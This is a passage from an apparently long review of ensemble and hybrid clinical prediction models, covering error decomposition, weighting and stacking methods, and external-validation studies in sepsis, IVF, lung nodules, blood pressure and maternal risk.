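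*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that the kind of validation should match the model's intended use. A hospital that builds a model for itself can rely on internal, temporal and silent testing before trying it in practice, while a model meant for many hospitals needs testing across institutions. This seems right, and the two kinds of evidence can support each other. If hospitals published their local results, including the bad ones, each hospital's results would serve as external validation for the others, and a small hospital could combine them with its own few cases.

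## How several models are combined and when this reduces error

An ensemble combines the outputs of several base models into one prediction. A hospital with three sepsis models, for example, could average their predicted risks for each patient instead of guessing which model suits its patients best. The average may be better or worse than the best of the three, depending on how much the models make the same mistakes. This depends in turn on the data and algorithms used to build them.

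### Different algorithms or different datasets

Developers can train several algorithms on one dataset and combine them. In *Does Using a Stacking Ensemble Method to Combine Multiple Base Learners*, Yang, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2023) did this separately in each of four databases, using a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees. *From Disease‐Specific Models to Broad Clinical Utility* recommends this kind of ensemble.

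No single algorithm performs best on every dataset, and combining several addresses this problem. But the base models are all trained on the same patients, so a local practice, such as measuring lactate only in patients who look ill, can cause all of them to make errors at another hospital.

The alternative is to train a separate model on each of several datasets, often with the same algorithm. Reps, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases*, combined logistic regressions from five US databases, four of insurance claims and one of electronic records. Each model learns some patterns specific to its own database, and averaging the models reduces the influence of patterns that differ between databases. This addresses variation between sites, but only the variation found among the original sites.

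Combining finished models is also practical because privacy rules often stop hospitals from pooling patient records. Federated learning also keeps the records at each hospital, but it requires a server to exchange model updates with every hospital, which Reps and colleagues say generally takes more than 30 rounds of communication. A hospital can share a finished regression model by emailing a short list of coefficients.

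### The error of an average

Suppose M models predict risks q₁ to q_M for a patient whose true risk is y, and their average is q̄. Each model's error splits into two parts:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Now square both sides and average over the models. The cross term is 2(q̄ − y) times the mean of (qᵢ − q̄), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

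(q̄ − y)² = mean of (qᵢ − y)² − mean of (qᵢ − q̄)²

When models are combined by averaging their predictions, the squared error of the average prediction equals the mean of the models' squared errors minus the variance of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called this variance "ambiguity". It measures how much the models disagree, and a hospital can calculate it without knowing any outcomes.

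If three models predict risks of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for a patient whose true risk is 0.5, their squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.0367. The average prediction is 0.4, and the squared distances of the three predictions from it are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.0267. The squared error of the average prediction is therefore 0.0367 − 0.0267 = 0.01.

The squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error of its members, but it can be larger than that of the best member. In this example, two of the three models have the same squared error as the average, 0.01. If the true risk were 0.7, the spread would still be 0.0267, but the average would have a squared error of 0.09, nine times that of the model that predicted 0.6.

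The identity also holds if y is the outcome itself, 1 or 0, so the Brier score of an average is never worse than the mean of the members' Brier scores. However, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people wrongly cite the result as the reason all ensembles work. The result applies only to squared error and an ordinary or weighted average. When three models vote on a yes-or-no answer and two are wrong about a patient, the vote is wrong, although one model was right.

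The AUROC has no such guarantee either. Suppose one model gives a patient with sepsis a risk of 0.6 and a patient without it 0.5, while a second model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The first model ranks the pair correctly, but the averages are 0.35 and 0.7, so the ensemble ranks it wrongly.

### Correlated errors

The identity describes one patient at a time. To see how much averaging helps in general, suppose that each model's errors have variance σ² and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of M errors is the M variances plus the covariances of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

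[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

| Number of models | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.90σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 5 | 0.84σ² | 0.36σ² |
| Unlimited | 0.80σ² | 0.20σ² |

Adding models reduces only the part of the error that the models don't share. Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.8. Combining five models reduces the typical error by 8% at the higher correlation and by 40% at the lower one. Algorithms trained on the same patients and predictors are probably closer to the higher correlation, because they all lack the same information, such as how much support a patient has at home.

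More disagreement between models does not always make an ensemble more accurate, since bad models also disagree. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks that classify handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the ensemble of larger networks did better because its individual networks were more accurate.

### Bagging and boosting

Some algorithms are already ensembles. Bagging, for example, trains one algorithm on many random resamples of the same patients and averages the resulting models' predictions. When Wood and colleagues bagged decision trees, adding trees did not change the average quality of the individual trees, and the whole improvement came from greater disagreement between their predictions.

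A random forest also restricts each split in a tree to a random subset of the predictors. This lowers ρ but makes the individual trees noisier, which raises σ². On the handwritten digits, the forest did worse than plain bagging with few trees and better with many. The formula predicts this pattern, since a single tree has variance σ², while the average of many trees has variance close to ρσ².

In boosting, each tree corrects the earlier ones. This can also reduce bias, so the formula for an average of similar models does not describe boosting. A study that compares "an ensemble" with "a single model" may be comparing two ensembles, because the "single model" can itself be a set of decision trees, as Epic's second sepsis model is.

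### Errors that every model shares

The variance formula covers only errors that average out to zero. Suppose instead that model i overstates a patient's risk at a new hospital by bᵢ. A weighted average then overstates it by

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_M b_M

If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the bias of the weighted average is at least as large as the smallest individual bias bᵢ. So if every model overstates the risk, every such average does too. For example, if the true risk is 10% and the models predict 14%, 16% and 21%, the plain average is 17%, and no such weights can bring the average below 14%.

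Among bowel cancer patients in Graz who had surgery alone, 62% stayed free of recurrence. An average of the models from Johns Hopkins, Rotterdam and Yokohama would have predicted roughly 24%. The three models' predictions would also have been close to each other, which might reassure a doctor who took agreement as a sign of accuracy.

A lower outcome rate, better treatment or a different definition of the outcome can make all the models err in the same direction. A shortcut available at every training hospital, such as recognising a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, can have the same effect.

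Reps and colleagues reason that an ensemble of miscalibrated models will be miscalibrated. This is true when the models err in the same direction, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. For shared errors, Reps and colleagues recommend recalibration. A hospital that knows only how common the outcome is among its patients can shift all the predictions up or down to match. Correcting the spread of the predictions requires data on individual patients' outcomes.

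### Choosing the weights

Most combination methods calculate a weighted sum of the base models' predicted risks for a patient. They differ in where the weights come from and in what the new hospital has to supply.

| Method | Weight on model i | Needed from the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1/M | Nothing |
| Performance weighting | (AUROCᵢ − 0.5) divided by its sum over all models | Nothing |
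| Similarity weighting | sᵢ divided by its sum over all models, where sᵢ is the similarity of model i's patients to the new ones | Average values of the predictors |
| Mixture of experts | gᵢ(x), which depends on the patient's data x | Nothing beyond the patient's own data |
| Stacking | Estimated by regressing outcomes on the models' predictions | Outcomes, if the weights are to suit that hospital |

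When a **simple average** does badly, the usual reason is that a poor model counts as much as a good one. Equal weights can still be close to the best available. *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning* (Guan, Parmigiani and Patil, 2019) shows that, for linear regressions from different studies, the best weight for model i is proportional to 1/(h + eᵢ), where h is the error from differences between studies, which is the same for every model, and eᵢ is the error from model i's limited data. The best weights are therefore nearly equal when h is much larger than every eᵢ.

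If two models have eᵢ of 0.01 and 0.04 and the hospitals do not differ (h = 0), the best weights are 80% and 20%. If h is 0.09, the best weights are 57% and 43%. The more hospitals differ, the less it matters that one model had more patients. Estimating the weights also adds error, which a plain average avoids.

**Performance weighting.** With AUROCs of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the formula gives weights of 40%, 33% and 27%, so it differs little from equal weighting unless the AUROCs are far apart. Each AUROC comes from the model's own database, where a wide range of risk or data leakage can inflate it, so a flawed model may get the most weight. *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction* includes a scheme that weights each model by how well it predicts in the other studies, which is a fairer test.

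The weights must also sum to one. Reps and colleagues tried a version that gives each model a weight of (AUROC − 0.5)/0.5 without rescaling. Four models with AUROCs of 0.75 then get a weight of 0.5 each, so if all four predict a risk of 10%, the ensemble predicts 20%. This version appeared to have the worst calibration of those they tried.

**Similarity weighting.** In *Hierarchical Resampling for Bagging in Multi-Study Prediction*, Loewinger, Patil and colleagues (2021) measure the similarity of two datasets as one divided by the distance between their average predictor values. A hospital can calculate this before it has observed any outcomes. The simplest version counts irrelevant predictors as much as important ones, so in their simulations they gave more weight to predictors with large coefficients.

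Reps and colleagues also tested a version that measured similarity only by mean age, as 1/(1 + difference in years). Their electronic-records database had a mean age of 49, and the other four had mean ages of 35, 41, 50 and 75. The formula gives the models from those four databases weights of 9%, 16%, 70% and 5%, so the ensemble relies mostly on one model and loses much of the benefit of averaging.

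For the database of people aged 65 or older, whose mean age is 75, the weights on the other four models range only from 19% to 30%. None of those models comes from a similar population (the closest has a mean age of 50), but the weights don't show this because they are rescaled to sum to one. Similarity of predictors also doesn't show whether patients with the same predictors have the same risk.

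A **mixture of experts** weights the models differently for each patient. The version that Reps and colleagues tested uses only the model whose training population had the mean age closest to the patient's age. If the available models have mean ages of 35, 41, 50 and 75, a 62-year-old gets the third model and a 63-year-old the fourth, so a patient's predicted risk could jump at 63. A gating function that changes the weights gradually would avoid the jump, but someone would have to choose or estimate it. The tested version does no averaging, and it generally ranked patients by risk less accurately than the single models did.

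### Stacking

Stacking trains a second model, the meta-learner, to combine the base models' predictions. David Wolpert proposed it in 1992, and Leo Breiman showed in 1996 that non-negative weights work well, according to Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022), in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*. The name "Super Learner" dates from a 2007 proof about its behaviour in large samples. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez (2026), in *Super Learner*, describe the standard procedure:

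1. Divide the patients into, say, ten groups, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, train every algorithm on the other nine, and have each resulting model predict the risk of the patients in the fold set aside.
3. Repeat this for each fold. Every patient now has one prediction from each algorithm, made by a model that never saw that patient. These are the out-of-fold predictions.
4. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise the squared difference between the patients' outcomes and the weighted average of their out-of-fold predictions.
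5. Retrain every algorithm on all the patients.
6. For a new patient, apply the weights from step 4 to the predictions of the models from step 5.

Training the meta-learner on out-of-fold predictions, which reflect each model's error on patients outside its training data, keeps it from favoring models that overfit. A decision tree that keeps splitting until each patient has a separate branch can reproduce every outcome in its training data. If the meta-learner were trained on those predictions, it would give the tree all the weight and a sound regression none, and the ensemble would do badly on new patients.

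A simpler option is to hold out one group of patients to train the meta-learner. Yang and colleagues trained the base models on 75% of the patients and the meta-learner on the remaining 25%. This takes less computing but leaves less data for training the base models.

Rare outcomes limit what stacking can learn. Phillips and colleagues suggest an effective sample size equal to the number of patients or five times the size of the smaller outcome group, whichever is lower. A hospital with 10,000 stays and a 2% sepsis rate has 200 cases, so its effective sample size is 1,000. They recommend more cross-validation folds when this number is small, so that each model trains on nearly all the data. Each fold should contain about the same share of cases, and each patient's records should all be in the same fold.

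Step 4 can also use a different criterion. Minimising squared error suits most purposes, and a likelihood criterion suits predicted probabilities. Choosing the weights to maximise the AUROC makes sense only if ranking is all that matters.

An ensemble's weights do not show whether it predicts well. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez demonstrate the weight calculation on random numbers that stand in for three models' predictions and the outcomes of 400 patients. The models still get weights of 31%, 50% and 20%, although none of them predicts anything. Phillips and colleagues recommend comparing the ensemble with its base models and keeping whichever has the lowest cross-validated error.

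In large samples, a Super Learner performs about as well as the best of its candidate algorithms, or better. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez introduce the method partly as an answer to models that deteriorate in new settings, but this guarantee does not cover that problem, because the proof assumes that existing and new patients all come from the same distribution.

### Stacking models from different hospitals

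With data from several hospitals, researchers can give more weight to models that predict well across hospitals than to models that predict well only where they were trained. In the basic design that Loewinger and colleagues describe, each hospital's model predicts outcomes for patients at every hospital, and researchers then regress the actual outcomes on these predictions to get the weights.

Each model still makes one set of predictions for the patients it was trained on. *Cross-study Learning for Generalist and Specialist Predictions* (Ren, Patil and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of this with two hospitals and no predictors, where each "model" is just the average outcome at one hospital. If the first hospital reuses its own patients to choose the weights for its future patients, its own average always fits best and gets all the weight, even if the hospital has only a handful of patients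 and could gain from the second hospital's data.

The reuse also makes the ensemble seem more accurate than it is. For future patients at the first hospital, the overstatement shrinks as the number of patients grows. For an unseen third hospital, it averages τ² + 1/n, where τ² is the variance of the true means between hospitals and n is the number of patients at each, so it stays above τ² however many patients there are. Leaving out each model's predictions for its own hospital avoids the problem, although the estimate then tends to be pessimistic. With many large hospitals, both approaches come close to the best possible weights.

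The right weights also depend on where the ensemble will be used. Ren, Patil and colleagues call an ensemble meant for hospitals outside the data a generalist. If the hospitals are interchangeable, each should count equally when researchers choose the generalist's weights. A specialist is meant for one particular hospital, and researchers should choose its weights using data from that hospital's patients, including their outcomes. *Optimal Ensemble Construction for Multi-Study Prediction* (2021) describes a way to avoid reusing data when building a specialist, without dividing the patients into folds.

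When a specialist fails, it is usually because too few patients had the outcome. Reps and colleagues fitted their meta-learner, a logistic regression, to 1,000, 10,000 or all of the patients in the new database. Most of the 21 outcomes they studied occurred in fewer than 1% of patients, so a sample of 1,000 often had fewer than ten cases from which to estimate four weights and an intercept. These ensembles generally ranked patients worse than the single models did. With all the data, the weights and intercept corrected the ensemble's calibration as well as combining its models.

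### Pooling the patients instead

Hospitals that can share records could pool their patients and train one model instead of averaging separate models. Guan and colleagues compared the two approaches for linear regression. Pooling gives a lower error when the relation between predictors and outcome is similar across hospitals, because one large dataset yields more precise estimates than several small ones. Beyond a certain amount of variation between hospitals, averaging gives a lower error.

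For one predictor and many hospitals with n patients each, the two approaches are equal when the variance of the predictor's effect between hospitals is

residual variance / [(n − 2) × variance of the predictor]

If both variances on the right are 1 and each hospital has 102 patients, the threshold is 0.01, so averaging does better when the standard deviation of the effect between hospitals is above 0.1. With 1,002 patients each, the standard deviation only needs to be above about 0.03, because each hospital can then estimate its own effect well.

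Variation between hospitals favors averaging because averaging treats each hospital as one example of how hospitals differ, while a pooled regression gives large hospitals more influence. If one hospital has 900 patients and another has 100, about nine tenths of the pooled estimate comes from the first, even though a third hospital may resemble the second. When hospitals are the same size and have similar patients, the two approaches give nearly the same result, so it hardly matters whether the variation is above or below the threshold. The theory covers only linear models, so it is a rough guide for a sepsis model made of decision trees.

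Loewinger and colleagues build artificial datasets by drawing patients from some of the hospitals in random proportions, for example 30 from the first, 10 from the third and 60 from the fifth. They then train a model on each dataset and average the models. One setting controls how many hospitals contribute to each dataset, from a single hospital to nearly all of them. In their tests, an intermediate value often worked best.

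### Interpretability and maintenance

An ensemble is usually harder to explain than its members. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert may want to know which measurements caused it. If heart rate raised one base model's risk score and white cell count raised another's, the explanation has to combine both, and a third model may have given a low score.

Some combinations of regressions can be reduced to a single formula. Averaging the predictions of several linear regressions is the same as averaging their coefficients, so the ensemble is still a single regression. Logistic regressions also reduce to one formula if the developers average the log-odds instead of the probabilities. For risks of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, averaging the log-odds gives a combined risk of 0.39, compared with 0.40 from averaging the probabilities. A mixture of a regression, a random forest and a neural network can't be simplified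 in this way.

An ensemble also needs every input that any of its members uses. If the laboratory changes the code for a test, one member may lose that input while the others work normally, and the combined score may change too little for anyone to notice. Staff therefore have to monitor the members as well as the ensemble. When a supplier updates one member, the hospital should recheck the weights, calibration and alert threshold.

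Reps and colleagues included the plain average in their comparison because the simplest model that performs well is often the easiest to put into use. For the same reason, a single model is preferable to an ensemble unless the ensemble performs clearly better on new patients.

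## Whether combined models hold up on new patients

An ensemble can lose accuracy at a new hospital and still be the best model available there. Suppose its AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, while that of its best base model falls from 0.89 to 0.76. Combining the models helped, even though the ensemble generalized poorly. If the best base model had also scored 0.80 at the new hospital, the other models would have added work without improving the AUROC there. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test the ensemble and its base models on the same outside patients, and several published studies leave out part of this comparison.

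### The case for hybrid ensembles

Zhang and colleagues set out three principles in their March 2026 Perspective, *From Disease‐Specific Models to Broad Clinical Utility*. Developers should combine different learning algorithms instead of searching for a single best one, because their strengths may be complementary. They should test the candidate models on several independent groups of patients, for example from different regions, and choose the one with the best average performance. They should also explain the predictions with SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations), a method that estimates how much each of the patient's measurements contributed to a prediction.

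SHAP adds a patient's measurements in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a model's predicted risk of sepsis is 5% without any measurements, 15% with only the lactate level, 9% with only the heart rate and 25% with both. Lactate raises the predicted risk by 10 points if it comes first and by 16 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 13 points. Heart rate gets the average of 4 and 10, which is 7. The shares add up to the full rise of 20 points. The method works for any mix of algorithms, which makes it convenient for ensembles. But Zhang and colleagues warn that when measurements are correlated, small changes in the data can change the shares a lot, and that the shares don't show what causes the outcome. Explaining a prediction also doesn't make it more accurate at another hospital.

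Zhang and colleagues also concede that combining models "does not guarantee improved generalization under substantial distributional shifts". The concession is significant because they present the framework partly as a solution for models that don't transfer between clinical settings. They are right, because a weighted average of models cannot remove an error that all the models share. Combining algorithms mainly protects a team against choosing the wrong one.

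Choosing the model with the best average across several cohorts is sensible because a model that suits only one hospital will do badly on average, but those cohorts then no longer provide an independent test of the chosen model. The Perspective does not discuss this weakness in the principle about validation. In the earlier example of ten equally good models, the top scorer on a single test set looked about 0.03 better than it really was. With scores averaged over three test sets of that size, the top scorer would still look about 0.016 too good, which is more than some ensembles gain over their best base model. For an independent test, researchers need to keep at least one cohort out of the selection and use it once, at the end.

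The Perspective contains no new experiment. Its examples come from earlier work by members of the same team, including a model of survival in heart failure and another for patients having robot-assisted rectal surgery. Zhang and colleagues say that most clinical ensembles are static, meaning that developers choose the algorithms and weights by hand and don't change them afterwards. They suggest that future ensembles could adjust the weights from one group of patients to the next, within limits that keep the model interpretable. Evidence on whether any of this helps on new patients has to come from studies that have tried it.

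### Models from different databases

Reps and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They studied people who had started drug treatment for depression and predicted who would have each of 21 outcomes, such as a stroke, a fracture or a seizure, within a year. Their five US databases cover quite different people. One covers employees and their families aged 65 or younger, another covers people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), and a third covers people aged 65 or older with insurance that supplements Medicare. The other two cover all ages. They used 469,000 patients from the Medicaid database, 161,000 from the Medicare database and about 500,000 from each of the other three.

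For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression on each database, with age, sex, and earlier diagnoses and drugs as predictors. They then set one database aside and combined the models from the other four in seven ways: a plain average, four weighted combinations, a mixture of experts based on age, and stacking. They tested the ensembles and the four single models on the database they had set aside, and repeated this for each of the five databases.

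Some groups of patients are harder to rank than others, so the researchers also needed to know what AUROC was achievable in each database. To estimate this, they trained a local model on the database set aside and tested it on a fifth of that database's patients. An outside model that ranks patients as well as the local one has lost almost no accuracy in ranking by being applied to a new database.

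The plain average and the weighted combinations all came close to this benchmark. The single models were usually slightly below it, and their results varied more between outcomes and databases. Weighting the models by AUROC, age or similarity had no clear advantage over weighting them equally. Reps and colleagues don't report an average gain from combining models, but there was little room for improvement because the single models were already close to the benchmark.

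The greater consistency may matter more to a hospital than the small gain. Some models transfer to new data better than others, as models from one of the all-ages databases did compared with those from the Medicare database. A hospital without its own outcome data cannot check which of several published models will suit its patients, and averaging them makes a very bad choice less likely.

Stacking generally did worse than the single models when it had only 1,000 or 10,000 local patients to learn from, because too few of them had the outcome. With all the local patients, stacking came close to the benchmark, a model trained on the hospital's own data, but did no better than the plain average. A hospital with that much data could train its own model instead.

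Averaging did not fix calibration. The mean predicted risk rarely matched the observed rate in the new database, whether the prediction came from one model or several, except when stacking had plenty of local data. This is because outcome rates differed between databases. One outcome occurred in 0.6% of patients in the Medicare database and in 1.7% to 5.1% in the other four. Models trained on those four, and their average, will overestimate the risk for Medicare patients unless the predictors account for the whole difference. An ensemble of this kind can rank patients by risk at a new hospital, but the hospital would have to recalibrate it before showing anyone the predicted percentages.

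Differences in outcome rates can also distort the weighting, because a model that predicts higher risks has more influence on the average. Suppose a model from a database where the outcome is common predicts risks of 10% and 12% for two patients, while a model from a database where it is rare predicts 2% and 1%. The averages are 6% and 6.5%, so the ensemble ranks the second patient higher, even though the second model gave the first patient twice the risk. Reps and colleagues suggest rescaling the models so that their mean predictions are equal, but they did not test this or try leaving out weak models.

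All the data came from the United States, and the researchers had converted the databases to a common format, with the same definitions of diagnoses and outcomes. Hospitals that differ in which patients they test for lactate, or in how they define sepsis, would be a harder test. The all-ages insurance database also includes people much like those in the employee and Medicare databases, which may have made the weighting by age look better than it would elsewhere.

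### Different algorithms trained on the same patients

Yang and colleagues tested something closer to what the Perspective recommends. They also studied depression patients and the same 21 outcomes, but took 100,000 patients from each of three US insurance databases and a German database of electronic records. Within each database, they stacked a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees. They then used the other three databases as external tests, comparing the stacked model with each of its three base models.

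On average, stacking raised the external AUROC slightly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the 12 comparisons, one for each of the three algorithms in each of the four development databases. The exceptions were logistic regression in two databases and boosted trees in one.

The largest gain from stacking was over boosted trees. For two of the four databases, logistic regression alone did about as well as stacking three algorithms. Yang and colleagues measured only the AUROC, so it is unknown whether stacking improved calibration in the new databases.

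*Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* quantifies a similar comparison. An early-warning score had flagged patients on ordinary wards as high-risk. Doctors read the records, excluded the 38% of cases without a true deterioration, and decided which treatments each remaining patient had needed to survive. The models predicted the need for each of ten treatments, such as antibiotics, fluids or a transfusion, from the data available when the score first rose. The researchers trained them on 1,858 patients from three health systems and tested them on 622 patients from a fourth, Loyola University Medical Center.

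| Model | AUROC, all test patients | AUROC, patients not yet on the treatment | Average rank (all patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking ensemble | 0.781 | 0.743 | 1.7 |
| Boosted trees | 0.769 | 0.737 | 2.5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.720 | 3.1 |
| Neural network for all ten treatments | 0.749 | 0.712 | 3.9 |
| Separate neural network for each treatment | 0.744 | 0.699 | 3.8 |

The AUROCs are averages over the ten treatments, with more weight given to common treatments. The ensemble came first on four treatments, second on five and third on one. This consistency is an advantage because nobody can know in advance which algorithm will do best for a given treatment. But the practical alternative is to use boosted trees for every treatment, and the ensemble's AUROC was only 0.012 higher than theirs. Among patients not yet on the treatment, for whom a recommendation matters most, the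 difference was 0.006.

The rankings for the rarer treatments are also uncertain. Only 29 of the test patients needed steroids, and with so few cases an AUROC of 0.73 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.84. The patients at Loyola were similar in age and sex to those in the training data, so results might differ at a hospital whose patients are less similar.

The ensemble also tended to be the best calibrated, while the neural networks were poorly calibrated. However, tuning the neural networks took far more computing than tuning the other models, and a hospital would have to run and maintain all the models. The researchers leave clinicians to decide whether the gain justifies the extra computing and maintenance.

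Performance varied much more between treatments than between models. The average AUROC across the five models was 0.866 for drugs that correct the heart rhythm and 0.660 for anticoagulants. The models' inputs included heart rate but not chest X-rays or physical examination findings, which doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe diuretics, for example. Combining the models in an ensemble cannot supply this missing information.

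An IVF study by Guo and colleagues, which Shahzad and colleagues summarise, found an even smaller benefit. Guo and colleagues compared ten algorithms and three ways of combining them on 8,389 treatment cycles, and validated their models on 2,058 cycles from a second hospital. The ensembles improved on the best single model by at most 0.006 in AUROC. Shahzad and colleagues do not specify whether this gain was measured on data from the original hospital or the second one, so it is only indirect evidence about new patients.

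In Guo and colleagues' study, extra information raised the AUROC by 0.053, about nine times the largest gain from combining algorithms. The AUROC rose from 0.678 before treatment to 0.731 just before embryo transfer, when the models could also use the response to hormones and the quality of the embryos. The later prediction cannot replace the earlier one, though, because the two inform different decisions.

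More impressive results for IVF ensembles come from internal tests. One stacked model had an AUROC of 0.999 on 2,000 records from the UK register, while a more careful pre-treatment model reached 0.794 on data from the same register. Shahzad and colleagues regard near-perfect values as a sign of design problems. The team that tried three ways of dividing its data and kept the best reported an AUROC of 0.93 for its ensemble and 0.92 for its best base model. The choice of split could easily explain that difference.

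### Hybrid models for lung nodules

In lung imaging, a "hybrid" model usually combines radiomics with deep learning. Radiomics software calculates predefined measurements, such as texture and edge sharpness, from an outlined nodule, while a deep-learning network learns its own features from the image. The two parts therefore differ from each other more than three algorithms that share one table of predictors do, although all the information still comes from the same scan.

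Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, reviewed 22 studies with 9,768 ground-glass nodules, which look like hazy spots on a CT scan. The models in these studies had to distinguish invasive cancers, for which surgeons usually remove a whole lobe of the lung, from non-invasive growths that need a smaller operation.

| Type of model | Pooled AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Prediction interval for a new setting |
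|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) | 0.80–0.95 |
| Deep learning | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.78–0.94 |
| Radiomics | 0.89 (0.86–0.91) | 0.75–0.92 |

These rows pool partly different studies, so the patients differ as well as the models. Comparisons on the same patients are more reliable, but there were few of them. In five such comparisons, hybrid models outperformed radiomics by 0.05 (interval 0.03 to 0.07). In four, they outperformed deep learning by 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05). The comparison with deep learning matters most because deep learning is the better of the two parts, and hybrid models may have no advantage over it.

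The figures also provide little evidence of how the models would perform at other hospitals. The 16 hybrid estimates come from only six studies, and the pooled results include performance on the data used to develop the models. Dong and colleagues list external validation for just two of the six studies, and one of those predicted a different outcome, whether a tumour had spread through the air spaces of the lung. (Across all model types, they count nine studies with external validation in one part of the paper and six in another.) The median test set had about 90 nodules.

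Every study came from China, South Korea or Japan. Many of the patients were women who had never smoked, while in Western screening programmes such nodules are more common in older smokers and more often partly solid. The hybrid models may well work in those programmes, but none of the studies tested a model on patients outside Asia.

### Two ensembles that did much worse elsewhere

In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) built an ensemble to estimate the average blood pressure of intensive-care patients from other data, such as heart rate, laboratory results and age. They trained it on 7,167 patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on 1,060 from eICU, both public databases of intensive-care records. They measured performance with R², the share of the variation in blood pressure that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average for everyone,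 and negative for predictions worse than that.

For systolic pressure, R² fell from 0.248 in MIMIC-III to −0.024 in eICU, and the typical error rose from 14.8 to 18.7 mmHg. Predicting the group's average for every eICU patient would have been slightly more accurate than using the model.

The ensemble consisted of a random forest and two versions of boosted trees. All three are sets of decision trees, and Azam and Singh trained them on the same patients, so their errors were probably highly correlated. They compared the ensemble's external result only with its own internal result. The study shows that combining the algorithms did not prevent the failure, but we can't tell whether it made the failure better or worse because there is no external result for any of the three alone.

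Missing data were one possible cause. eICU lacked six of the 22 predictors, so Azam and Singh filled them in with typical values from MIMIC-III. They then rebuilt the model with only the 16 predictors available in both databases, and R² fell from 0.214 to −0.115. They conclude that the relation between the predictors and blood pressure differs between institutions.

That may be right, but the two models must have been tested on different patients, which makes the comparison less reliable. In eICU, the smaller model had a worse R² than the original but a smaller typical error (17.3 mmHg instead of 18.7), which could not happen if both were tested on the same patients. The figures imply that blood pressure had a standard deviation of about 18.5 mmHg in the original model's test and 16.4 mmHg in the smaller model's.

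R² was still negative (−0.141) after Azam and Singh reweighted the MIMIC-III patients to resemble those in eICU. Recalibration raised R² from −0.170 to 0.024, but they fitted the correction to MIMIC-III patients, so the experiment does not show what recalibration with local outcomes would have achieved.

The other example is an ensemble that identifies high-risk pregnancies from age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, summarises the study, which appeared in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. The ensemble stacked a random forest, boosted trees and a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary that best separates two groups. The researchers trained it on public Asian datasets, after removing 1,987 duplicate records, and tested it on 382 records from three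 hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

| | Internal test | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.964 (0.955–0.972) | 0.865 (0.822–0.905) |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |

An AUROC of 0.865 would still be respectable for many clinical models, but the calibration is more worrying. Predicted risk in Nigeria differed from observed risk by about 23 percentage points on average across groups of patients with similar predictions, a measure called the expected calibration error.

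The model performed worst in the third of women with the highest blood glucose, where the AUROC was 0.581 (0.430 to 0.732) and it wrongly flagged two thirds of the women who were not at high risk. Some drop in AUROC is expected in this group because blood glucose is one of the model's few inputs and varies less among these women. The interval is also wide because the group had only about 127 women. But a clinic that relied on the overall AUROC would not have noticed the high rate of false alarms in this group.

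Yesil reports that logistic regression and simple recalibration preserved performance better than complex ensembles did, but gives no figures, so we can't tell how large any advantage was or whether it was in ranking or calibration. The claim is plausible, because a flexible model can fit more of the peculiarities of its training data, but it is weak evidence that regression is the better choice.

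The summary reports that models trained on one public collection had an AUROC of 0.920 in the Nigerian hospitals, while models trained on another had 0.816. This difference of 0.104 is more than eight times stacking's lead over boosted trees at Loyola. Finding out which training data suited their patients would have helped the Nigerian hospitals more than adding another algorithm.

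## Combining models with rules, clinicians and language models

Ensembles of algorithms trained on the same patient records gain little, partly because their members make many of the same errors. Treatment guidelines, radiologists and language models draw on knowledge from other sources, so adding one to a prediction model could help more. Researchers call all of these combinations hybrid, but the combinations differ in what happens when their parts disagree.

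| What is combined | What happens in a disagreement | Why the errors might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline rules and a learned model | The rule overrides the model | The rules come from guidelines, the model from patient records |
| A clinician's score and a model's score | A formula weighs one against the other | Clinician and model judge separately and use different cues |
| A clinician who sees the model's output | The clinician decides | The cues differ, but the output can sway the clinician |
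| Several language models, with or without physicians | A formula ranks the proposed diagnoses | The models come from different developers, and physicians have treated patients |

### Guideline rules around a learned model

A written rule can guarantee that the software avoids a known danger, which a model's training cannot. For example, if a rule bars a drug in severe kidney failure, the software removes that drug from the recommendations for those patients, however highly the model ranks it.

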